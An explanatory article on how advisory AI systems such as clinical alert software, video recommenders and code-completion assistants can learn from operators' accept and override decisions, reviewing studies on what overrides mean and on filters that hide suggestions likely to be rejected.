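# Learning from human accept and override decisions in advisory AI systems

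## How an advisory system learns from the people it advises

An advisory AI system recommends an action or an answer, and a person, called the operator, decides whether to follow it. For example, hospital software suggests a drug to a doctor, a video app suggests what to watch next, and a coding assistant suggests the next lines of a program. The operator can accept, modify or reject the advice, and modifying or rejecting it counts as an override. Many advisory systems keep an interaction log of what they recommended and how the operator responded, which developers can use to train the next version.

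The log of accept and override decisions is attractive because it takes little effort to collect. Operators produce it in large amounts during their ordinary work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code completion model in the editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. But a response to advice does not show whether the advice was right. A doctor may accept a poor suggestion out of habit or reject a good one for lack of time, and the log records only "accepted" or "rejected".

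### One turn of the loop

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe AI-advised decision making as a cycle of four steps. The environment supplies a case, the system suggests an action, which may be wrong, the person decides what to do, and the environment returns a reward. The reward depends on the decision, the best action (which stays hidden) and costs such as the time spent. Learning from operators adds a fifth step, where the record of the episode is added to the training data.

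*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a constructed example from a clinic. A 67-year-old patient with heart failure sees a primary care clinician. The system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, as guidelines do. This type of drug cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician could accept the advice and write the prescription, or modify it, for example by changing the dose, but instead rejects it and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Over the following weeks, a blood test or a hospital admission may show how the patient fared. The developer later retrains the system on the record of this case and many others.

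The length of a learning cycle varies widely. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its completion model and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole process takes about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent. Singh and colleagues propose monthly updates for the model that scores clinical recommendations, because outcomes are logged 30, 60 or 90 days after the decision. A cycle that lasts only hours can learn only from the operator's response and what happens soon after.

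### The record and what it leaves blank

Singh and colleagues write each interaction as a structured record. In plain words it has seven fields:

(case, advice, response, action, operator, context, outcome)

The response is what the operator did with the advice, and the action is what the operator then did about the case. The two are the same when the operator accepts the advice. The same seven fields fit the other main kinds of advisory system.

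| Field | Drug recommendation | Video recommender | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Diagnosis, test results, current drugs | Viewing history | Code around the cursor |
| Advice | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor | A video | Greyed-out lines of code |
| Response | Accept, modify or reject | Click or skip | Press Tab or keep typing |
| Action | Prescription or referral | What the person watches | The code that stays in the file |
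| Operator | The clinician, with their skill and experience | The viewer | The programmer |
| Context | Payment contract, clinic rules, time available | Place in the feed | Project, stage of the work |
| Outcome | Hospital admission within 90 days | Satisfaction, later visits | Whether the program works |

Real logs seldom contain all seven fields. The case field is incomplete whenever the operator has information that the system lacks. For example, a patient may tell the clinician that they have stopped taking their tablets. If nobody enters this in the chart, a sensible override looks arbitrary in the log.

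The action field is often blank or wrong, because software records a click more easily than what happened afterwards. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. To override an alert, a prescriber had to pick a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended". A pharmacist then reviewed the patients' charts. Of the 121 overrides that carried this reason and that the researchers considered appropriate, only 43 led to the monitoring. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the proportion could well be higher among their colleagues. When a clinician rejects a recommendation, the log also doesn't show what they preferred instead, unless the software links the rejection to their next order for the same patient.

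Operators give the least useful context when they have to type it in. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The most common menu entry, chosen for 43.3% of them, was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that an override took place. For another 37.7%, the physician chose the entry indicating no reason. Physicians typed an explanation in fewer than one case in 200, and about two thirds of those explanations were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

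Outcomes go missing for more ordinary reasons: patients change insurers, get treatment elsewhere, or decline slowly in ways billing codes don't capture. Even a complete log contains only the outcome of the action taken, so nobody observes how the patient who got the referral would have done on the drug.

A coding assistant's log can hold very little information about each decision. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the log of GitHub Copilot's August 2022 version, which records the time of each event, the programmer's action, the code sent to the model and the suggestion. Pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and continuing to type counts as rejecting it. Over two weeks, 535 programmers at Microsoft saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, an acceptance rate of about one in five.

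This log doesn't record whether the programmer was reading the suggestion, thinking about something else or looking up documentation. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time, and one that also had the programmers' labels was right 83.6% of the time. Many rejections therefore depend as much on what the programmer is doing at the time as on the suggested code. Some systems define rejection even more loosely. The coding plugin in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* reports a rejection whenever the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so it counts a suggestion as rejected even when the programmer has stepped away from the computer.

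Newer logs record more kinds of data. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company may train on data from individual Copilot accounts from 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out. Business customers are exempt. The listed data include suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Recommender systems also record more than they used to. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the system that ranks posts on the social network X predicts 15 kinds of response to each post, including replying, lingering, choosing "not interested" and blocking the author.

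### Labels, proxies and causes

A training label is the answer that a learning algorithm treats as correct for a given example. The algorithm adjusts the model to match its outputs to the labels as closely as possible. If the developer takes the labels straight from the log's response field, the model learns to predict acceptance, even if the developer intended it to learn something else.

Acceptance then serves as a measurable proxy for what matters. For example, GitHub's announcement cites higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as evidence that training on Microsoft employees' data had brought "meaningful improvements". The higher rates may well reflect better code, but acceptance would also rise if the suggestions had only become easier to accept.

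A reward model is a model trained on human responses to score how good an output is. The usual version, which Singh and colleagues extend, is the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices. It gives every option a score *R* and assumes that

P(a person prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))

Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option that leads by one point is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the log as probable as possible. When the clinician rejects the drug and refers the patient, the pair "referral over drug" is added to the data. Training on that pair raises the referral's score and lowers the drug's, and the formula has no term for the clinician's reason.

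The false positive rate is the share of cases needing no warning in which the system warns anyway. People easily confuse it with the share of warnings that are false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that the system warns about 45 of those and 95 of the 950 safe ones. The false positive rate is 10%, but 95 of the 140 warnings, or 68%, are false. A doctor could therefore override about two-thirds of the warnings without making a mistake.

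Two things can be correlated, meaning they occur together more often than chance would produce, without one causing the other. If the log shows more hospital admissions among patients whose clinicians chose referral over the drug, the delay before the cardiology appointment may have caused the admissions, or the clinicians may have referred patients who were already sicker and would have been admitted anyway. The log looks the same in both cases. Singh and colleagues want to check their reward model against patient outcomes, but they concede that such a check is only as good as the causal analysis behind it.

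### Where the practice came from

Clinical advice of this sort began on paper. The *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* (2012) dates the first study of reminders to clinicians to 1976, and computers later made it practical to attach such prompts to every prescription. Clinicians overrode many of them. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (2006) called override rates of 54 to 91% "disturbingly high". It acknowledged that an override is sometimes the right decision, but held that almost all the alerts in the studies it cited had been valid. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) still opens by stating that physicians' overriding is considered the main reason these systems fall short in preventing harm from drugs. Researchers in this tradition treated the override rate as a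 measure of failure and looked for ways to lower it. Singh and colleagues argue instead that each override is a piece of expert judgement that the system can learn from.

Designers of recommender systems used people's reactions as data from the beginning. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, built a system to help readers of online discussion groups find articles they would like, based on other readers' opinions. Early methods for training search engines needed experts to judge which documents were relevant. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, instead used records of users' clicks, which required no extra work from anyone. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005, reprinted 2017), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, then tracked users' eye movements, compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements,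 and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased".

The third line of work trains language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Singh and colleagues recount that Christiano and colleagues established the method, which first learns a reward model from human preferences and then trains a system to score well on it, and that Ouyang and colleagues applied it to language models. The typical annotator is a paid worker who compares two outputs and has no use for either. Coding assistants such as Cursor now take the reward from programmers during their own work, who have a stake in the result but no particular duty to judge the suggestion fairly.

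### Three targets in one log

A developer who trains an advisory system on accept and override decisions could want it to learn any of three things: what operators accept when the system shows it to them, what they would choose without advice, or what is correct. The recorded decisions are direct evidence only of the first.

In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) had 26 British general practitioners each work through 20 simulated prescribing cases with answers that experts had validated. They prescribed for each case unaided, then again after seeing advice that Goddard had arranged to be correct 70% of the time. They were right in 50.4% of cases before the advice and 58.3% after it. The advice led them to change a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

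Goddard chose cases of medium and high difficulty and fixed the error rate of the advice, so these levels do not describe an ordinary doctor's surgery. Still, in this study, a system that learned to reproduce the doctors' final prescriptions exactly would be right 58.3% of the time, less often than the advice the doctors were given. Combining many doctors' answers to the same case would cancel some of the errors, but not the errors they share, which bad advice can cause. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews, a wrong suggestion from a supposed AI system cut the proportion of correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced radiologists.

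The targets are harder to separate in video recommendation because no expert can say what a person should watch. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes going beyond clicks and watch time by asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules for inferring interest marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. The survey probably reflects what people value better than watch time does. But viewers were rating videos the system had already picked for them, so the survey doesn't measure what they would have looked for on their own.

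Singh and colleagues extend the heart failure example to three clinicians who receive the same recommendation. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, finds both in range and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows the guideline but has never started this drug independently, so she refers the patient to cardiology. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts because she accepts 95% of the system's recommendations. The log records two acceptances and one rejection, though the drug is the right choice in all three cases. Without the recommendation, the nurse practitioner would probably have made the same referral, and the log does not show what the third clinician would have done.

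## What an acceptance or an override says about the advice

The table below lists the main causes of overrides and acceptances, using the recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor as the example.

| Response | Cause | Example | Was the advice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Wrong advice | The system missed a test result that makes the drug unsafe | No |
| Override | Private information | The patient mentions that the drug made them ill before | No, but the system could not have known |
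| Override | No time | The appointment is ending and another problem is more urgent | Probably |
| Override | Local protocol | Only cardiologists may start the drug at this clinic | Yes, but it reached the wrong person |
| Override | Lack of skill | The clinician has never started the drug and refers the patient | Yes |
| Override | Unread alert | The clinician closes the window by reflex | Unknown |
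| Acceptance | Agreement | The clinician checks the patient's kidney function and agrees | Probably |
| Acceptance | Habit | The clinician accepts almost everything | Unknown |
| Acceptance | Haste | Accepting takes one click, while rejecting requires a reason | Unknown |
| Acceptance | Fear of blame | The clinician has doubts but feels safer following the system | Doubtful |

An override gives the developer a reason to change what the system recommends for such a patient only if the cause was wrong advice or private information. Other causes may be reasons to change when the advice appears or who receives it.

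### Causes in practice

Many overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that advised primary care doctors on treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. For 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose from a menu was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which implies disagreement with the advice. Users also typed 98 comments. In some, they disagreed with the recommendation. In others, they left the matter to another physician, reported that the patient could not tolerate the drug or complained about the interruption.

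Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert misfires if a doctor starts before the pharmacist has finished. An override then points to a fault in the alert's trigger, even though the advice to check home medicines is sound.

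Whether clinicians override an alert can depend more on the patient's history than on anything in the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about NSAIDs, a group of common painkillers, for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken NSAIDs before and 4% of the rest. When they overrode a warning for a patient who had taken NSAIDs before, they may have had good evidence that the patient tolerated the drug, or simply have renewed an old prescription.

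Override rates also vary between operators. In the Korean emergency department studied in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors in training overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%, although one might expect experienced doctors to need the alerts least. Override rates were also higher for the least severely ill patients (69%) than for the most severely ill (57%).

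Evidence on fear of blame comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release arrested people before trial, often with a recommendation from software. Albright, an economist, compared cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges bearing less of the liability for a bad outcome when they follow the algorithm.

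The pressure can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A developer who trained on decisions from those weeks would see acceptance rise even though the advice had not improved.

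### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right to

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Alsaidan and colleagues found that physicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Almost 80% of those alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to reach a nine-milligram dose could set off several of these duplicate-drug alerts.

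A high override rate could mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. To find out which, researchers have pharmacists or physicians check each override in a sample against the patient's chart and written criteria. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the reviewed studies, next to the results from the Saudi hospitals.

| Alert type | Override rate (Poly and colleagues) | Overrides judged appropriate (Poly and colleagues) | Overrides judged appropriate (Alsaidan and colleagues) |
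|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% | 62% of 37 |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% | 84% of 37 |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | 89% of 36 |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% | 86% of 37 |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% | No sample |

Reviewers in the earlier studies found that doctors were nearly always right to override allergy alerts. In the Saudi sample, allergy alerts had the worst results of any alert type, and only 43% of 37 overrides were appropriate for newly recorded allergies. A developer therefore can't assume that an override means the same thing in every hospital.

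The Saudi reviewers also checked whether each of the 307 alerts they examined had fired as designed. They found that 246 had, and that 244 of the 307 overrides were appropriate. At least 183 alerts must therefore have fired as designed and still been appropriately overridden, so a rule can be sound in general but unhelpful for a particular patient.

Doctors' overrides look less justified for alerts about kidney function. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts, and that only 85 of the 289 overrides reviewed (29.4%) were appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating.

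The share of overrides judged appropriate depends strongly on the reviewers' criteria. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of 496 overridden interaction alerts, or 68.2%, to be appropriate. Poly and colleagues list another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, by several of the same researchers, in which the figure for interaction alerts was 12%. Slight and colleagues first judged each override largely by the drug combination and the severity of the possible harm. They then checked the charts and found that the clinician had taken the appropriate follow-up action in 214 of the 338 cases. Counting only those 214 overrides as appropriate lowers their figure from 68% to 43%.

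There is some evidence that the reviewers' verdicts correspond to real danger. In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 per 100 they judged appropriate. Reviewers also tend to agree with one another. The kappa values in the review range from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But agreement shows only that the reviewers apply the criteria in the same way, and they too see only what somebody wrote in the chart.

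### Asking operators for their reasons

The obvious remedy is to ask users why they overrode the advice. Many systems do this with a menu of reasons, but some reasons on the same menu are more reliable than others. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians' reasons about a patient's past were more reliable than their stated intentions. When clinicians said that a patient had already tolerated a combination of drugs, the patient had taken both for long enough to support this in 63 of 78 cases. When they promised to adjust the dose, they did so in 21 of 35 cases, and they kept promises to monitor the patient even less often.

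Each hospital also words its menu differently, which makes the results hard to compare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned a common scheme, which Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) present in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*. It sorts reasons into six domains:

- The recommendation does not apply to the patient.
- It arrives in an unsuitable context, such as the wrong point in the work.
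- The recipient disagrees with the evidence behind it.
- The recipient is concerned about the possible health outcomes.
- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is not convenient or feasible.

The team collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 reasons from six health systems and software suppliers, then revised the scheme after interviews and an exercise in which participants sorted real reasons into the draft categories. The scheme is meant for analysts, who translate each hospital's own menu of reasons into the common terms. Boxwala and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of reasons was not representative, some reasons were hard to interpret without context, and their validation was limited. Better categories also can't make an entry such as "Physician Approved Override" informative, because it gives no reason. The scheme has no separate domain for lack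 of skill, so a clinician who doesn't know how to start a drug would probably have to call the recommendation infeasible. Singh and colleagues propose a different set of five types, each tied to a particular change in the model.

Typed comments can contain reasons not listed in any menu. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) describe an alert advising insulin for emergency patients. Doctors often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that a logical error made the alert miss some earlier doses. Another team used comments to find malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules it examined.

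Comments are difficult to review because there are so many of them. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed 85,886 in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues took 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked two physicians and the language model GPT-4 to summarise the reasons given in the comments on each alert. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for accuracy (4.5 for both). The experts found no invented reasons in GPT-4's summaries.

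The study is small, and a completeness score of 3.4 means the experts were closer to neutral than to agreeing that nothing important was missing. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably write better summaries, but it would still summarise only what people chose to type. The experts checked the summaries against the comments, not patients' charts, so an accurate summary could repeat a poor excuse. Comments are therefore better for discovering causes than for estimating how common each one is.

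### What the click hides

The time an operator takes to respond can show whether they considered the advice. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested a coding assistant with nine developers over two months. They classed any rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, because pilot studies had suggested that programmers who responded this fast had not read the suggestion.

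| When the suggestion appeared | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Blind share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| After a pause adjusted to recent acceptance and the current task | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

Acceptance more than tripled, but blind rejections explain little of the change. Removing all 453 of them from the keystroke phase would have raised its acceptance rate only to 5.3%. Many badly timed suggestions may have stayed on the screen longer than 0.3 seconds, or the pause may have given the model more of the line to work from. The phases also ran one after another, so the developers may have been doing different work in each. Discarding instant rejections will remove some noise from the log, but it will probably leave most of the effect of timing.

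What a user does after accepting a suggestion can be as informative as the acceptance itself. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 students in an introductory programming course solving a problem with an assistant that suggested one line at a time. On average, a student pressed Tab to accept a suggestion and kept it 17.1 times, immediately edited it 17.7 times, and deleted it 0.6 times. A log that recorded only the Tab key would show about 35 acceptances per student, even though students immediately changed or deleted about half of them. Some students accepted far more suggestions than others.

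Hutchison and colleagues count an edited suggestion as a rejection. This is debatable, since a student may have changed one variable name in an otherwise useful line. The students also sometimes typed out a suggestion by hand. Based on Mozannar and colleagues' description, GitHub Copilot would log this as a rejection because the student kept typing.

The assistant also planted deliberately misleading suggestions, such as code that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. Students who pressed Tab more often accepted more of these (a correlation of 0.73). This is partly because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too. But it also suggests that the heaviest users of Tab did little filtering, so their acceptances are weak evidence that a suggestion was good. How often students pressed Tab was almost unrelated to how many of the final tests their programs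 passed (a correlation of −0.10).

Doctors can also reverse an acceptance. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts from the Korean emergency department where the log had shown that doctors overrode about 64% of alerts. The log counted 200 of the 382 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. But many doctors had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

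The reviewers judged only 7.3% of the 382 alerts relevant to the patient. The share was 7.0% among alerts logged as overridden and 7.7% among the others, so in this sample the logged response barely indicated whether an alert was relevant. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts because doctors often overrode them, so neither the low relevance nor the high override rate represents the whole system. Their reviewers also agreed only moderately about relevance, with a kappa of 0.47. But the re-entered prescriptions are on record, and a developer could find them by linking each alert to the patient's later orders.

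### Whether overriding improves decisions

Two field studies, one of child welfare and one of bail, examined whether people override the right cases and reached different conclusions.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scores the risk that a child will have to leave home at 18 or higher, it labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of real entries, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

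De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each worker should have seen and compared it with the displayed score. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The workers had listened to the call and could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their success partly to their access to the records, because these still held the correct history.

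*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favourable result for bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

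These overrides are hard to test because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges, who had released similar people. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest. This separates a judge's skill at identifying risky defendants from the judge's general leniency or strictness.

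On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better than the algorithm were about six people. The average result is more secure because it held under several definitions of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also cite similar findings from other fields, including a study in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires.

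The two studies differ most in what they count as a correct decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the tool's own corrected score. Their result shows that workers could often notice a faulty input, but not that the workers' overrides would protect children better than a properly working tool would. The bail algorithm had no known fault, and the judges had to predict defendants' behavior better than it did.

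The working conditions differed too. A call worker could check a suspicious score against the family's records, while the judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge and where the defendant lived, but many judges used these badly. The less successful ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The successful judges reported paying more attention to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

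Overrides can also be unfair in ways that an average hides. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release. In Allegheny County, by contrast, introducing the tool did not significantly change existing disparities. A system that learned from the Kentucky overrides could learn the judges' unequal treatment along with whatever they knew.

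Whether an override improves a decision also depends on the goal. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment and found that its recommendations might be too severe unless one regards a new crime as sufficiently harmful. A judge who releases someone against such a recommendation may be weighing the same risks differently. In child welfare, the score was meant to be one consideration among several. Workers must also consider the details of the call, recent investigations and available resources, so they can believe the score and still have good grounds to override it.

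In another test in the bail study, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from the information the original algorithm had. The less successful judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, probably because it reproduced their general pattern without their inconsistencies. The successful judges did better than their imitations, which suggests that they relied on information the model did not have.

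## Using predicted acceptance to decide which advice to show

Developers can use the log without changing the advice itself, by training a separate model to predict whether the operator will accept a recommendation. The system then hides recommendations that the operator would probably reject. This filter adds no new errors to the advice, but it can keep the operator from seeing a correct recommendation. Using the same predictions to choose among several recommendations is riskier, because it favours the one the operator is most likely to accept, even if another is better.

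### When a suggestion is worth the interruption

Mozannar and colleagues built a filter for GitHub Copilot from the two weeks of data on 535 programmers. Their starting point is the programmer's time. A suggestion takes time to check, and sometimes the programmer also has to wait for it. A programmer who accepts it then only needs to edit the code, while one who rejects it still has to write the code. The expected time with the suggestion is therefore

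waiting + checking + P(accept) × editing + P(reject) × writing

The suggestion is worth showing only if this total is less than the time needed to write the code unaided. If writing takes as long after a rejection as it would with no suggestion, the break-even probability of acceptance is

P* = (checking + waiting) / (writing − editing)

Suppose some code takes 30 seconds to write, or 10 seconds to edit from a suggestion, and the suggestion takes one second to arrive and three to check. Then P* is 4/20, or 20%. Showing a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance would raise the expected time from 30 seconds to 32, and showing one with a 40% chance would lower it to 26.

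P* differs from one suggestion to the next, and the log has too little information to calculate it. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They therefore predicted only the probability of acceptance, and chose the filter's cut-offs by how often it would hide something the programmer wanted. The formula shows why acceptance matters, but the filter doesn't show that hiding a particular suggestion saves time. The filter also ignores any benefit from a rejected suggestion that gave the programmer a useful idea.

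### The Copilot filter and its arithmetic

The filter has two stages. When the programmer pauses, a first model uses the code and the recent session to predict whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, before Copilot has generated one. If the prediction is confident enough, the filter uses it to decide whether to show a suggestion. For example, a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next one. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion, and the filter decides using a second model, which takes into account the suggestion's content and length and Copilot's confidence in it.

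The first stage saves computing time, but the second is more accurate. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen accepted suggestion a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.63 without information about the suggestion and about 0.80 with it. It predicted the responses of new programmers with 81.1% accuracy, only slightly better than always predicting rejection, which would be right almost 80% of the time.

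The log also has no labels for the programmer's state of mind, which greatly improved predictions in the smaller study of 21 programmers. A live filter doesn't have these labels either, and asking for them could interrupt a programmer more than the suggestion itself.

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the filter on past sessions not used to train it. It could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would also not have needed to generate 12.9% of all suggestions. If computing time were ignored, a more aggressive version could have hidden 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those suggestions.

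The paper projects that the aggressive version would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. This is too high. Programmers had accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which is 4.6 of every 100 suggestions originally shown. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among the 47.1 suggestions still on display:

(22.5 − 0.529 × 8.7) / 47.1 = 17.9 / 47.1 = 38.0%

The published calculation subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances, or about one per 100 suggestions, when it should subtract 4.6 acceptances per 100 suggestions. The same error affects the milder version, where the paper reports a gain of 7.2 percentage points but a direct count gives 5.8. The table shows the corrected figures per 1,000 suggestions.

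| | No filter | Milder filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Rejections avoided | 0 | 240 | 483 |
| Acceptances lost | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Acceptances remaining | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The acceptance rate rises even though programmers accept fewer suggestions. The aggressive filter would hide about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time they would save by not seeing the other 483. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure the time saved. They expected their projected rate to be an overestimate and called for a user study to test whether the filter makes programmers more productive. They also recommended a keyboard shortcut to show hidden suggestions. GitHub has since put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

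### Completion filters in 2026

Live tests at the software company JetBrains show the same trade-off. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for the company's code editors. A trigger model determines whether the editor requests a completion, and a filter model determines whether the editor shows the result. The researchers compared users with and without the filter in three programming languages.

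The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48% in relative terms, but the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, and the groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each. Still, the share fell in all three languages, as the team's tests on past data had suggested. The filter also included a few fixed rules, such as removing code that would not compile, so the higher acceptance rate can't be attributed to the prediction model alone.

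The trigger model had a larger trial, with over 1,700 users in each group. The team set it to block about 20% of requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that users changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a completion. A calculation from old logs, like the one for Copilot, assumes people would have kept working the same way.

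Neither measure shows whether programmers work faster. Acceptance rates correlate with how productive programmers feel, but de Moor and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought they were 20% faster when they were about 20% slower. Retraining the models is also awkward, because the team has to switch off the existing models to collect responses to the suggestions those models would have blocked.

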